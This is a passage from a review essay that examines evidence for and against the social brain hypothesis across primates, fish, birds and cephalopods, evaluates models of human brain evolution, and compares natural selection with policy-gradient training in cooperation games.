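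The last row is for a 1981 dataset by Heinz Stephan and colleagues, which provided most of the evidence linking group size to the neocortex. No single feature was statistically significant in that small sample, but the best-fitting model included group size and diet. In the larger samples, group size appeared in only two of the seven best models, while home range appeared in all seven.

Even the effect of home range was modest. Powell and colleagues estimate that a species with ten times the range of another has a brain about 6 per cent larger in one dataset and 10 per cent larger in the other. Body size alone explained 77 per cent of the variation in brain size in Isler's data and 73 per cent in the other dataset. Adding all five features raised these figures only to 80 and 75 per cent.

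The second row of the table casts the most doubt on settling the dispute this way. The species, brains and statistical method were the same, but the answer changed because two compilers had recorded the animals' behaviour differently. One reason the records differed is that group size varies within a species. In one study population, groups of yellow baboons ranged from 8 to 44 members. A comparative study replaces that range with an average, which depends on which groups fieldworkers happened to observe.

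Powell and colleagues concluded that researchers can no longer support the social brain hypothesis by claiming that brain size correlates strongly with group size after controlling for ecology. They didn't conclude that ranging drove brain evolution. Species that eat fruit usually travel further to find it, so diet and home range are hard to separate.

### The neocortex and the rest of the brain

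In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) replied that the conflicting studies had measured different things. They collected 44 published analyses of primate brains and counted how often each brain measure correlated with social life. The neocortex ratio did in all six tests, but relative brain size did in only seven of fifteen. The pattern reversed for diet. Leaf-eating species had smaller relative brains in six of seven tests, while the neocortex ratio correlated with ecological measures in only one of five.

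They argue that relative brain size mainly reflects whether a species can supply a large brain with energy, while the neocortex ratio and absolute brain size reflect how much information it can process. They also argue that controlling for body size changes the question to whether a brain is larger than expected for the body, and the answer to that question can change because the body shrank.

That objection is reasonable, but using absolute size causes a different problem. Large animals differ from small ones in many ways, and any of these could produce a correlation with brain size. In Shultz and Dunbar's tests, absolute brain volume predicted two measures of intelligence and one of complex behaviour. It didn't significantly predict any of the three once body size was included, although brain and body size are so closely correlated that a regression can hardly separate their effects.

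The six out of six is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Many of the studies share brain data, as Shultz and Dunbar acknowledge, so they aren't independent. Barton's analysis of 43 species, which Grabowski and colleagues list, linked the neocortex to diet as well as group size. Powell and colleagues found the group-size effect in whole-brain volumes once they restricted their sample to Stephan's species, changing only the sample. The choice of species therefore explains at least part of the disagreement, whichever brain measure is better.

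Shultz and Dunbar next tried to work out the order of causes with a path analysis, which fits a series of regressions and shows the results as arrows between variables. They used the ecological data from Powell and colleagues but, unlike them, found that group size and fruit-eating predicted whole-brain size. In a smaller sample with separate neocortex measurements, group size was associated with a larger neocortex, and fruit-eating with a larger remainder of the brain. In their causal order, neocortex size comes before group size and limits how large a group a species can hold together.

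Regressions between group size and neocortex size can't establish a causal order. Each predicted the other equally well, as any two correlated variables would. Large groups might have selected for larger brains, larger brains might have allowed larger groups, or a third factor such as predators might have favoured both. Any of these would produce a correlation, and a path analysis can only show how well the data fit a causal order the researcher has proposed.

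Their work also casts some doubt on the idea that cooperation in particular requires a large brain. They recorded which of eleven behaviours each primate genus shows and looked for behaviours that occur together. Coalitions and policing grouped with deception, tool use, innovation and social learning, and genera with more of these behaviours had larger brains. Shared infant care, cooperative breeding and joint defence of a range formed a separate group, and genera with more of these had smaller brains in absolute terms. Small bodies may explain this, since the negative relationship was no longer significant after controlling for body size, but there was no sign that helping to raise others' young goes with a larger brain.

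### When the brain grows after the body

In the newest contribution to the primate dispute, Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn compared pairs of related species to test the brain lag hypothesis, an old idea that a species evolves a larger body first and a larger brain later. If the hypothesis is right, the larger species in a recently separated pair should have a small brain for its body, but the larger species in a pair that separated long ago should not. They found no such pattern, and no relationship between relative brain size and group size.

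Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, repeated the test with the same brain data but newer, genetic estimates of when the species separated. This time, relative brain size rose with the age of the split (correlation about 0.45). Among monkeys and apes, brains caught up with the body and then exceeded the predicted size, and pairs of species with a larger difference in relative brain size also had a larger difference in group size (correlation 0.61).

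Dunbar takes this as support for the view that primates needed larger brains to live in the groups that protected them from predators, and adds that fruit and bigger bodies helped to meet the energy demand of those brains. This explains the link between diet and brain size without treating diet as the cause.

The statistics are less convincing than the account. Dunbar tested six possible causal orders among group size, brain size and body size, and only one was significant, at p = 0.028, which is weak evidence after six tests. In that order, group size drives brain size, whereas in the 2022 path analysis group size was downstream of brain size. Both could be true if a need for larger groups selects for larger brains and brain size then limits group size, but the correlations don't show this.

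Dunbar also sorted the pairs into five clusters and reported an average correlation of 0.93 within the four that had more than one pair. But sorting the pairs by their distance from a sloping line almost guarantees that those in a cluster will lie close to a parallel line, so the result for the whole sample is more informative.

Dunbar used only Stephan's data because they provide brain and body weights from the same specimens. That is a good reason in a study of how brain and body change together, but it means the reanalysis can't test the objection that group size matters mainly among the species Stephan chose.

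Grabowski and colleagues questioned the assumption, shared by most of the earlier studies, that adaptation is instantaneous. The standard correction for ancestry relies on this assumption, which implies that a species that recently switched to eating leaves should already have the brain size of a leaf-eater. They instead modelled brain size in 128 species as evolving gradually towards a value suited to each species' way of life. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 per cent of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain.

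Both sides could cite the result as partial support. Among species that don't specialise in leaves, brains grew faster where several males and females mate with one another than where females live alone and a male's range overlaps several of theirs. Over the 73 million years covered by the family tree, this would add up to a threefold difference in relative brain size. Yet doubling group size went with a brain about 3 per cent smaller, an effect that came mostly from lemurs and their relatives. Leaf-eaters' brains shrank, and Grabowski and colleagues suspect this happened because leaves require a large gut. If so, eating fruit didn't necessarily make brains grow.

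*Why big brains?* (2021) also found evidence for both explanations in primates. Diet appeared in all of its best models, and two measures of sociality correlated with whole-brain volume. So some aspect of social life probably affected primate brains, but group size is a poor measure of it.

### What group size leaves out

Group size may be part of the trouble, because it is easy to count but doesn't directly measure social difficulty. A yellow baboon has 7 companions in a group of 8 and 43 in a group of 44. If it also needs to know how its companions get on with one another, the number of relationships to know rises from 28 in the smaller group to 946 in the larger. If it only needs to recognise its relatives and whoever outranks it, the difference between the two groups might be small. Group size alone doesn't show which of these is closest to what the baboon has to do.

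*The Social Relevance of Numbers* (2025) favors a definition under which a society is complex if its members interact often, in many contexts and with many individuals, and repeatedly with many of the same ones. Some primates and crows whose groups keep splitting and re-forming do better on tests of impulse control and flexibility than species in more stable groups. But their social life may involve different demands rather than greater ones, since small, stable groups might require closer cooperation between fewer individuals.

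Insect colonies can be enormous, but *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (2026) points out that sterile workers can't gain by competing with one another to reproduce, so they don't need the strategies that such competition rewards. Workers can also specialise as colonies grow, which may leave each with less to think about. The study calls the evidence equivocal because workers in some ant species with larger colonies have relatively larger brains.

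The pattern isn't consistent among other animals either. *Why big brains?* found that ecological variables shape brain size in carnivores, although some earlier studies had reported a link with social life. Studies of birds have also conflicted. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* notes that earlier research has concentrated on animals that are closely related to us or, like us, highly social. That could have made the social explanation look more general than it is.

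### Two populations of one fish

Comparing animals within a species avoids many of these problems, because the animals share most of their ancestry, anatomy and diet. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, studied a small cichlid that shelters in empty snail shells in Lake Tanganyika. At one site the shells form dense beds and the fish have many neighbours. At another, 14 kilometres away, the shells are typically more than 10 metres apart and most of the fish live in pairs.

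The researchers filmed 17 fish to measure their behaviour directly, which few brain studies do. Fish on the dense beds averaged 5.9 neighbours within half a metre, compared with 0.9 at the other site, and interacted with other fish almost seven times as often. Fish at both sites fed at about the same rate. The researchers then measured the brains of 43 other fish from the two populations. At average body weight, brains from the dense beds were about 17 per cent larger. The telencephalon, a region involved in social decisions, was also larger relative to the rest of the brain, while the hypothalamus was smaller.

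The direct measurements make this a better test of social contact than most, and the similar feeding rates count against a simple explanation based on food. But the study compares only two populations, so any other difference between the sites could explain the difference in brain size. Measuring more fish at the same two sites wouldn't rule this out. Showing that brain size follows crowding would require several crowded sites and several sparse ones.

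The crowded fish also don't form stable groups. They interact with their neighbors, often by fighting or displaying, so their larger brains are at most evidence about frequent interaction, and reveal little about cooperation.

### From brains to performance

A brain measurement is only a stand-in for what an animal can do, and it can mislead. Powell and colleagues give the example of a lineage that switches from being active at night to being active by day. Its visual regions tend to grow and its olfactory regions tend to shrink, so total brain size may hardly change even though the animal now processes very different information. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) makes a similar case for comparing specific regions with specific mental abilities.

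Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the animals, but testing is slow. Shultz and Dunbar note that fewer than two dozen of about 250 primate species have taken the standard cognitive tests.

In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species. Lemurs from species with larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one. This suggests that group life improved a particular social skill rather than general intelligence. The result fits poorly with Shultz and Dunbar's view that primates have a flexible, general intelligence that they use in both social life and foraging.

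*Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (Schwob, Bettle and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to separate the effects of cooperation and competition on social cognition. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as knowledge and goals to others. The researchers compared 60 rhesus macaques, which have steep hierarchies and fight intensely, with 40 Barbary macaques, which are more tolerant and form more coalitions. The two species have similar brains and live in groups of similar size and composition. If competition drove the evolution of social cognition, the rhesus macaques should do better on theory of mind tests, and if cooperation did, the Barbary macaques should.

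Each monkey took three social tests. In the first, a person looked up, and the researchers recorded whether the monkey looked up too. In the second, a person watched a piece of fruit move into one of two boxes, then reached into either that box or the empty one. A monkey that understands what the person knows should be surprised by the reach into the empty box and look at it for longer. The third test used looking time in the same way to study whether monkeys understand goals. The person reached for one of two objects, the objects swapped places, and the person then reached for either the same object or the other one.

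Rhesus and Barbary macaques were similarly successful on every social test. But individual Barbary macaques were more likely to do well across the three social tests combined, which gives the tolerant species a slight advantage. The rhesus macaques were more willing to approach a strange object, so the tests could detect a difference in temperament.

Schwob and colleagues conclude that these skills may be useful for both competition and cooperation. That is plausible, since knowing what another monkey wants is useful both for stealing its food and for helping it. But both species could also have inherited the skills from a common ancestor, even if neither competition nor cooperation had mattered recently, and this is hard to tell from only two species. All the monkeys were male. The tests were also deliberately neutral, so they showed what the monkeys understood about others, not whether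 they would use that understanding to cooperate.

### Clever groups or clever individuals?

Some of the best-known evidence on cognitive performance comes from Australian magpies, which live in groups of different sizes. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, review their own work on these birds along with studies of other animals. Individuals in larger groups performed better on cognitive tests. *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* (2024) links the magpies' performance to aggression between group members.

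These birds belong to one species, so a difference between small and large groups may not have evolved. A magpie might become better at learning because it grows up with more companions to keep track of. Alternatively, groups of clever birds might lose fewer members and so become larger, or a rich territory might support both a large group and healthy brains. Social life affects cognition only in the first case, and the effect occurs within a bird's lifetime.

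The direction of causation is just as uncertain for individuals within a group. *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control* (Kaigaishi and Yamamoto, 2024) found that Japanese macaques more central in the grooming network were better at holding back a tempting response, but not at other tasks. Monkeys may learn self-control by managing many relationships, but those with more self-control are presumably also more popular grooming partners.

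The cichlids raise the same question. Fish brains change a lot in response to their surroundings, and Ma and colleagues cite evidence that living at higher density can enlarge the forebrain. The fish on the crowded shell beds could therefore have grown larger brains without differing genetically from the others. One test would be to raise young from both sites in identical tanks. If the difference disappeared, it would be a response to the environment, and if it persisted, it would probably be inherited. The researchers measured wild fish, so they can't separate these explanations.

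*Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, by Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, combined studies of many species and methods from a systematic literature search. According to *Does the Post‐Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?* (2025), it found general support for the hypothesis in comparisons between and within species and in studies of development. The gecko study adds that research is still biased towards mammals and birds, which limits how far the findings generalise.

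Because all three kinds of study support the link between social life and cognition, it is less likely to be an artifact of one method. The combined result is still an average of what researchers chose to study and managed to publish, and combining correlations doesn't show which causes the other. The three kinds of study also address different questions. A developmental study can show that company improves an animal's learning, but that could be true even if social life had never selected for a larger brain.

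Selection could have favoured better cognition only if cleverer animals left more offspring and passed on some of what made them clever. Ashton and colleagues report that members of larger groups had higher reproductive success in some cases, which is consistent with this. But members of a large group could raise more young simply because they have more lookouts and helpers, even if living in the group made none of them cleverer.

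## Do ecology and culture explain large brains better?

Comparing living species can't show why one lineage changed, and this matters most for humans, whose ancestors' brains tripled in size only once. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, instead used a model that predicts brain size in kilograms. They varied how the simulated individuals got their food to see whether a human-sized brain still evolved. It evolved when individuals mostly solved problems alone and could keep learning useful skills, whereas working with partners made the brain smaller.

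### Dividing energy among tissues

The model follows a population of females who, for simplicity, reproduce without mates. A female's body consists of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else, and her genes control how she divides her energy among the three as she grows. The brain uses some of its share to learn and remember skills, which help her extract more energy from her surroundings. A large brain can therefore bring in the energy it uses only if the skills are productive enough.

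She uses her skills on four kinds of challenge. In an ecological challenge, she works alone, for instance to find or process food. In a cooperative challenge, she and a partner of the same age combine their skills against the environment. In the other two, she competes, either alone against another individual or with a partner against another pair. The proportions of the four kinds stay the same throughout her life.

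González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mixture of challenges that best reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of several human species. For *Homo sapiens*, the best fit was 60 per cent ecological, 30 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. For Neanderthals it was 80 per cent ecological and 20 per cent cooperative.

These percentages only describe how individuals obtained their energy, so the 30 per cent for cooperation doesn't mean that cooperation caused 30 per cent of the brain's growth. More cooperation would have produced a smaller brain. The Neanderthals in the model evolved larger brains than *Homo sapiens* because they solved more problems alone. Competition between individuals started arms races in brain size, but large brains use so much energy that these races never led to a stable human-sized brain and body.

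A brain also reached human size only if further learning stayed worthwhile. This happens when the returns to learning diminish weakly, so that later skills still add a good deal of energy. If returns diminish strongly, a forager's first few skills provide most of the energy she will ever get, and a bigger brain soon stops being useful. Culture could keep returns from diminishing strongly, because someone who can draw on a population's accumulated knowledge always has something useful left to learn. But the model doesn't include culture, so this is an interpretation of how its returns diminish.

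The close fit to adult sizes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers adjusted three proportions to match two numbers, brain size and body size. They also set several other parameters by hand so that growth over a lifetime roughly followed human data, so the model's long childhood is less impressive too. A long childhood still needs explaining. McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that giving priority to brain growth keeps human bodies smaller, more vulnerable and less productive for longer, and that other apes don't grow this way.

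### Relying on a partner's skills

A simplified calculation shows why cooperation would shrink the brain. If each unit of skill halves a forager's chance of failing to get a meal, she succeeds 50 per cent of the time with one unit and 75 per cent with two, so the second unit raises her chance of success by 25 percentage points.

If she has a partner who also has one unit, they can pool their skills, and both eat if they succeed. Together they succeed 75 per cent of the time. If she learns a second unit, this rises to 87.5 per cent, so the same learning is worth only 12.5 points to her. Her partner also gains 12.5 points, without learning anything.

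When two foragers share the benefits of learning, each supplies all the energy for her own extra brain tissue but gets only half the benefit, so selection favours a smaller brain even though each eats more often than she would alone. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses more complicated equations but gives the same reason, that individuals who can rely on their partners' brains can avoid growing such an energy-intensive brain themselves.

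This applies to cooperation between peers, but other kinds of help can have the opposite effect. In the model, a human-sized brain can't evolve without substantial care from mothers or other adults. A young child has few skills, so others have to supply much of her energy while her brain grows.

### Selection for fertility

The 2018 version calculated only where evolution would end up. González-Forero's later version follows the brain as it evolves from about 0.6 to about 1.3 kilograms. Unexpectedly, it showed no direct selection for a larger brain at any point.

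In the model, a female's fertility depends only on how many mature ovarian follicles she has, which are the structures that release eggs. Her chance of surviving is the same at every age, whatever her brain size. Leaving out a constant for the supply of mutations, the change in brain size in each step of evolution is

the sum over all ages of (genetic link between brain size and follicles at that age) × (selection for follicles at that age).

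Selection always favours more follicles, so whether brains grow or shrink depends on the genetic link between brain size and follicle count. A mutation that directs more energy to the brain leaves less for follicles early in life. But a larger brain acquires more skills, which bring in extra energy that can produce more follicles later. If the later gain outweighs the early loss, the mutation spreads and brains get bigger. Challenging foraging and weakly diminishing returns create this positive link between brain size and late fertility. With no genetic link, brain size wouldn't evolve.

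González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, therefore call the human brain in this model a spandrel, meaning a by-product of selection for something else. The result had to come out this way because only follicles affect fitness directly in the model, as they acknowledge. If skills also helped individuals escape predators, there would be direct selection for skills too.

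A large brain can be a by-product and still be useful, because the brain supplies energy that the body turns into follicles. A biologist who counts indirect effects could reasonably call it an adaptation, at least in the early stages, when a larger brain typically raised fitness overall. By the time brains reached the size of ours, the overall effect of a larger brain on fitness had become slightly negative.

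### Where the predictions miss the fossils

Fossils provide a more independent test because the researchers fitted the model to where each species ended up, not to the route it took. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the predicted routes with the fossil record, assuming that each evolutionary step takes 11,500 years, an illustrative figure they haven't calibrated.

The modelled route to *Homo sapiens* fits the fossil record fairly well. Brains grow from the size of *Homo habilis* brains to the size of ours in about 250 steps, or 2.8 million years, which is roughly the age of our genus. They then shrink slightly, as human brains seem to have done, but by only about 20 grams, and the shrinking starts 180,000 years ago, much earlier than the fossils suggest.

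The other routes match the fossil record less well. In the model, *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reach their final brain sizes within about 1.1 million years of the start. In the fossil record, brains typical of *heidelbergensis* appear only about 600,000 years ago, more than 2 million years after the genus arose. The predicted brain size of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles, and the prediction for *Homo ergaster* also oscillates. The researchers attribute these swings partly to their method, which moved a simulated australopithecine abruptly into new conditions and let its body respond at once.

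Another problem is that early species in the model get food mostly by cooperating and later ones mostly by working alone. Researchers have little direct evidence of how extinct species divided their time, but González-Forero and Gómez-Robles admit that this order seems to conflict with the behavior of chimpanzees, who vary a lot in how much they cooperate to get food. The outcome also depends on the ancestor. Under the conditions that otherwise produce *Homo sapiens*, a small-bodied ancestor can lose its brain altogether. González-Forero concludes that the model shows why the human brain could have evolved but doesn't establish why it actually did.

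### Brains as stores of knowledge

Culture is only implicit in that model, but it is central to the cultural brain hypothesis, which Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues formalised in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. They propose that selection favoured brains for storing and managing information, whether an animal discovers it alone or learns it from others. Their model rests on three assumptions:

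- A larger brain lowers fitness if everything else is equal.
- A larger brain can hold more useful knowledge.
- More useful knowledge helps an animal survive or reproduce.

In the simulation, an animal's risk of dying before it can reproduce rises with the square of its brain size. Without knowledge, an animal with a brain of size 50 has a 25 per cent chance of dying, and one with a brain of size 100 is certain to die. Knowledge lowers this risk by an amount that depends on what the researchers call the richness of the ecology. Animals can learn by trial and error, from a parent, or later from other adults, and their tendency to use each method evolves. Groups with more knowledge can also support more members.

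Under most conditions, the simulated animals learned mainly by themselves, and under a narrower range they learned mainly from others. Brain size correlated strongly with group size among the social learners (0.72) and less strongly among the solitary learners (0.42). The correlation was strong among social learners because large groups offer more knowledge to copy and knowledge supports large groups. This might explain why group size goes with brain size in primates but not in carnivores, which learn less from one another. It would also mean that the correlation needn't come from the difficulty of managing relationships.

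A few species of social learners entered a third regime, in which brains and knowledge drove each other upwards. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an average member would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of working out the group's average level of knowledge alone. Four conditions made this runaway growth more likely:

- Learners copy very accurately. When the simulation began with solitary learners, this had to be close to perfect.
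- Ancestors are already fairly good at discovering things for themselves, since otherwise there is little worth copying. But if they are too good at it, copying has no advantage.
- The environment rewards knowledge well enough to offset the disadvantages of a large brain.
- Knowledgeable individuals have somewhat more offspring than others, but not many more.

The last condition is the least obvious. When a few knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, brains grew quickly through solitary learning, but variation disappeared and populations often died out before copying could become the main way of learning.

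The model combines social and ecological explanations, which makes it hard to use as evidence against either. "Useful knowledge" can mean how to crack a nut or how to deceive a rival. If the model is right, learning led to larger brains, but the model doesn't identify what the animals learned.

### A test in octopuses and squid

The solitary regime led to a prediction about animals that the researchers didn't have in mind when they built the model. Among species that learn alone, brains should be larger in richer habitats, and living with others should have little effect on brain size or even a negative one. Kiran Basava, Muthukrishna and colleagues preregistered their predictions and tested them in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. Cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, are a good test because many have large brains but live short, mostly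 solitary lives. Many also eat their own kind, which discourages living in groups.

The researchers collected data on all 79 species with comparable measurements of adult brains. They controlled for body size, ancestry and how much scientists had studied each species, and treated shallow water and the seafloor as richer habitats than deep water and the open sea. Their estimates, in standard deviations of (log) brain volume, were:

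| Feature | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lives on or near the seafloor | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Lives in groups | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

The predictions about seafloor habitat and minimum depth held. The estimate for maximum depth was in the predicted direction but less certain, and maximum depth is harder to measure reliably. Group-living species didn't have larger brains, even when Basava and colleagues left out octopuses and compared only squid and cuttlefish. The researchers also predicted a shorter juvenile period in larger-brained species, but the data on this and several other predictions were too patchy for firm conclusions.

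Basava and colleagues decline to interpret any of this causally. A rich habitat could select for larger brains, but larger-brained animals might also be better able to live in complex habitats. Or the habitat could favour some other trait that evolves together with brain size. Their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The habitat result is the stronger support for the model because it could easily have contradicted it. The prediction about group living was harder to contradict, since either no effect or a negative effect would have fit it. Living in groups also mostly means schooling here, and a squid in a school may have no lasting partners. The study is therefore evidence that large brains can evolve without a rich social life, but not that managing relationships has no effect on brain size in animals that have them.

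### Skills that help the group or the individual

The cultural brain hypothesis doesn't specify what animals learn, so it leaves open whether cooperative knowledge enlarges brains as much as selfish knowledge does. Markov and Markov (2020) simulated both kinds of knowledge in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*. Groups in their model compete for a fixed supply of food. Hunting skills increase a group's share, while tricks increase an individual's share of what its group obtains. Individuals occasionally invent a skill or trick and can learn others from group members. They need memory to store what they learn, and parents need more food to raise a child with a larger memory.

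The researchers varied competition between groups by changing how large a group could grow before it split. With a limit of 800, the whole population formed a single group and had no rivals. A limit of 40 produced moderate competition, and 15 produced strong competition.

When individuals could learn only tricks, brains grew most if there were no rival groups. Everyone needed tricks to avoid losing food to others, but the larger brains this produced slowed reproduction, which put a group at a disadvantage once it had rivals. When individuals could learn only hunting skills, brains stayed small without competition between groups, but grew even larger than in the tricks-only case when competition was strong. When individuals could learn both, brains grew at every level of competition.

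Hunting skills raise the same problem as the two-forager calculation, because the individual's family supplies the energy for the brain while the whole group shares the food. Strong competition between groups overcomes this because groups of poor hunters die out. That agrees with Gavrilets's finding that conflict between groups favours the ability to collaborate. The effect also depends on individuals rarely changing groups, since migration makes groups more alike. With four times as much migration, tricks still flourished but efficient cooperative hunting didn't develop.

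Markov and Markov chose most parameter values for convenience and didn't try to represent any real primate, so the pattern is more informative than the particular group sizes. It shows that whether cooperation enlarges brains is too general a question, because the same cooperative skill can favour large brains or have no effect on them, depending on whether groups compete.

### Two meanings of cooperation

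Cooperation means different things in González-Forero and Gardner's model and in the simulations by McNally and colleagues, where it selected for larger neural networks, so their seemingly contradictory results may not conflict. In McNally and colleagues' games, a player chooses whether to cooperate, and its partner may not reciprocate. A larger network helps the player respond to what the partner does. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, partners never cheat. Individuals face a set proportion of cooperative challenges, and their skills affect only how much energy they obtain.

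Each model therefore leaves out the task that enlarges brains in the other. González-Forero says that the brain model doesn't explicitly include managing relationships or manipulating information. In the simulated games, payoffs are fixed, so a cleverer player can't find more food, and no player gains from a partner's knowledge of how to find it.

The two-forager example can include both effects. A partner who pools her skill reduces the value of learning another unit from 25 percentage points to 12.5. But if some potential partners contribute nothing, recognising a good one becomes valuable. A forager with one unit of skill succeeds 75 per cent of the time with a helpful partner and 50 per cent with a useless one, so choosing correctly is worth 25 percentage points. Because cooperation makes foraging skill less valuable and social judgement more valuable, its effect on brain size depends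 on how much brain tissue each ability needs, which neither model can determine.

The models also differ in what they can show about brain size. Nodes in McNally and colleagues' simulated networks can't be converted into grams of brain tissue, so their result can't show whether the effect is large enough to produce a human brain. González-Forero and Gardner used measured energy requirements and could address that question, but only for the abilities they included in their model.

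Markov and Markov's mixed culture comes closest to combining the two, because hunters must store hunting skills and tricks for taking a larger share in the same memory. But they still can't choose their partners or refuse to share with a cheat.

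## How far does gradient training resemble natural selection?

In all the models of brain evolution, populations change through births and deaths, whereas a training procedure changes an agent by adjusting its weights. In simple cases, the two processes follow nearly the same equation. But the evolutionary models also depend on conditions that training often lacks, such as a varied population and a fitness penalty for a larger brain.

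### The replicator equation

Biologists describe selection among competing strategies with the replicator equation. If x is a strategy's share of the population,

rate of change of x = x × (the strategy's payoff − the average payoff).

A strategy spreads when it does better than average, and its share grows faster if more individuals already use it, because more of them are reproducing.

The replicator equation can also describe a single agent if x stands for the probability that the agent chooses an action. Many agents use a softmax policy, which stores a score for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to e raised to that score. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that a natural policy gradient changes these probabilities exactly as the replicator equation does. A natural gradient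 measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, whereas an ordinary policy gradient measures it by how much the scores change. The ordinary gradient therefore produces what the same paper calls a "warped" version of the equation. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace the distortion to an extra factor in the ordinary method, which multiplies the change in each action's score by that action's probability.

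Suppose the better of two actions brings a reward of 1 and the other brings 0, and the agent chooses the better one with probability x = 0.01. Its average reward is 0.01, and the log-odds of the better action, ln(x/(1 − x)), are about −4.6. The log-odds reach 0 when the agent chooses both actions equally often. For a softmax policy, they equal the better action's score minus the other's.

Under the replicator equation, the better action's share grows at a proportional rate of 0.99 and the other's shrinks at 0.01, so the log-odds rise at a rate of 1. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the better action's score rises at 0.01 × 0.99 and the other's falls at 0.99 × 0.01. The log-odds therefore rise at

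2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02,

which is about fifty times slower. The gap narrows as the better action becomes more common, but by then most of the time has passed. If the advantage stays at 1, the time needed to reach 50 per cent is:

| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1 per cent | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1 per cent | 6.9 | 506 |

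The time units depend on the learning rate, so a developer could shorten the times in either column by taking larger steps. But making an action ten times rarer adds only about 2.3 units to its recovery time under the replicator equation, whereas under the ordinary gradient, once the action is rare enough, it makes recovery take about ten times as long.

The delay arises because an agent learns about an action mainly by trying it. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that a rare action gets a relatively large update when the agent chooses it, but the agent chooses it too rarely for the large updates to compensate.

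### Recovering lost cooperation

This matters because the value of cooperation depends on what partners do. Suppose an agent has learned to defect 99 per cent of the time among defectors, and its partners then begin to return cooperation. Cooperating is now the better action, but the agent rarely tries it. If the partners are learning too, they may stop cooperating before the agent learns to cooperate.

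Hennes and colleagues showed a similar failure in a much simpler game. A player had to match an opponent who chose heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The player also had a third option that always lost. They measured regret, which is how much less the player earned than the best fixed choice would have. With the ordinary policy gradient, regret grew in proportion to the length of the game because the player was slow to switch to tails. With a method equivalent to the replicator equation, regret stayed constant. Hennes and colleagues then changed one line of the ordinary algorithm to remove the extra factor. The new version adapted faster in two small poker games and a bidding card game, even when the researchers reversed the rewards partway through training.

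The extra factor also slows change in the other direction. An agent that cooperates 99 per cent of the time rarely tries defecting, so it would be slow to learn that defecting earns more reward. Ordinary gradient training therefore tends to preserve whatever an agent already does, so the starting point matters more than it does under the replicator equation.

Removing the factor doesn't make cooperation worthwhile. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) applies the replicator equation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the population ends up defecting unless it starts with no defectors. In the donation game, this lowers the average payoff from nearly 4 to 0. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (Harper and Safyan, 2020) explains that the replicator equation raises the average payoff only in special cases. Faster learning helps cooperation recover only if something else, such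 as repeated meetings, has already made cooperating worthwhile.

Real populations don't follow the replicator equation exactly either, because it leaves out chance. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) gives a standard example in which a single new variant with a 1 per cent fitness advantage still has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. A softmax policy never reduces an action's probability to exactly zero, so rare cooperation can eventually return, whereas an animal population that has lost its last cooperator has to wait for a new mutation.

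*Direct From Darwin* (2026) summarises a law derived by Frank that covers natural selection, gradient descent, Newton's method and Bayesian updating. In each case, the change is a force multiplied by a metric (a rule for how strongly the system responds in each direction), plus bias and noise. The law is useful for comparing these processes, but it is too general to show that a result about cooperation in one process also holds in another. That depends on what supplies the force and the variation, which is where training and evolution differ most.

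### Scoring lives or actions

Natural selection responds to total payoff. In the simulations by McNally and colleagues, it worked without identifying which moves had earned a network's payoff. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, is designed to assign credit to particular actions. *AGAR* (2026) describes this as passing information about the outcome backwards along the sequence of events that produced it.

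Assigning credit to individual actions can make learning much faster. An animal's number of offspring is a single figure that reflects thousands of decisions, while a policy gradient can adjust the probability of each decision separately. But the credit can go to the wrong action or be too small. Suppose sharing food lowers an individual's reward by 1 now and raises it by 5 ten rounds later. Under natural selection, the net gain is 4 if the animal lives to receive it. In training with a discount factor of 0.8, the later 5 is worth only about 0.54, so sharing becomes less likely. A discount factor of 1 would remove this bias, but random variation in the rewards from many other actions could still hide the benefit of sharing.

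Selection also acts across generations. A mother who helps her young can have more grandchildren as a result, and the tendency to help spreads with them. In ordinary training, the reward for an agent's actions doesn't include anything that happens after the episode ends. So if a cooperative strategy spreads in an evolutionary model because of its benefits over a lifetime or across generations, that result applies less strongly to trained agents. For them, the benefit has to arrive within the episode, and soon enough for the training procedure to connect it to the action.

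### Many variants or one policy

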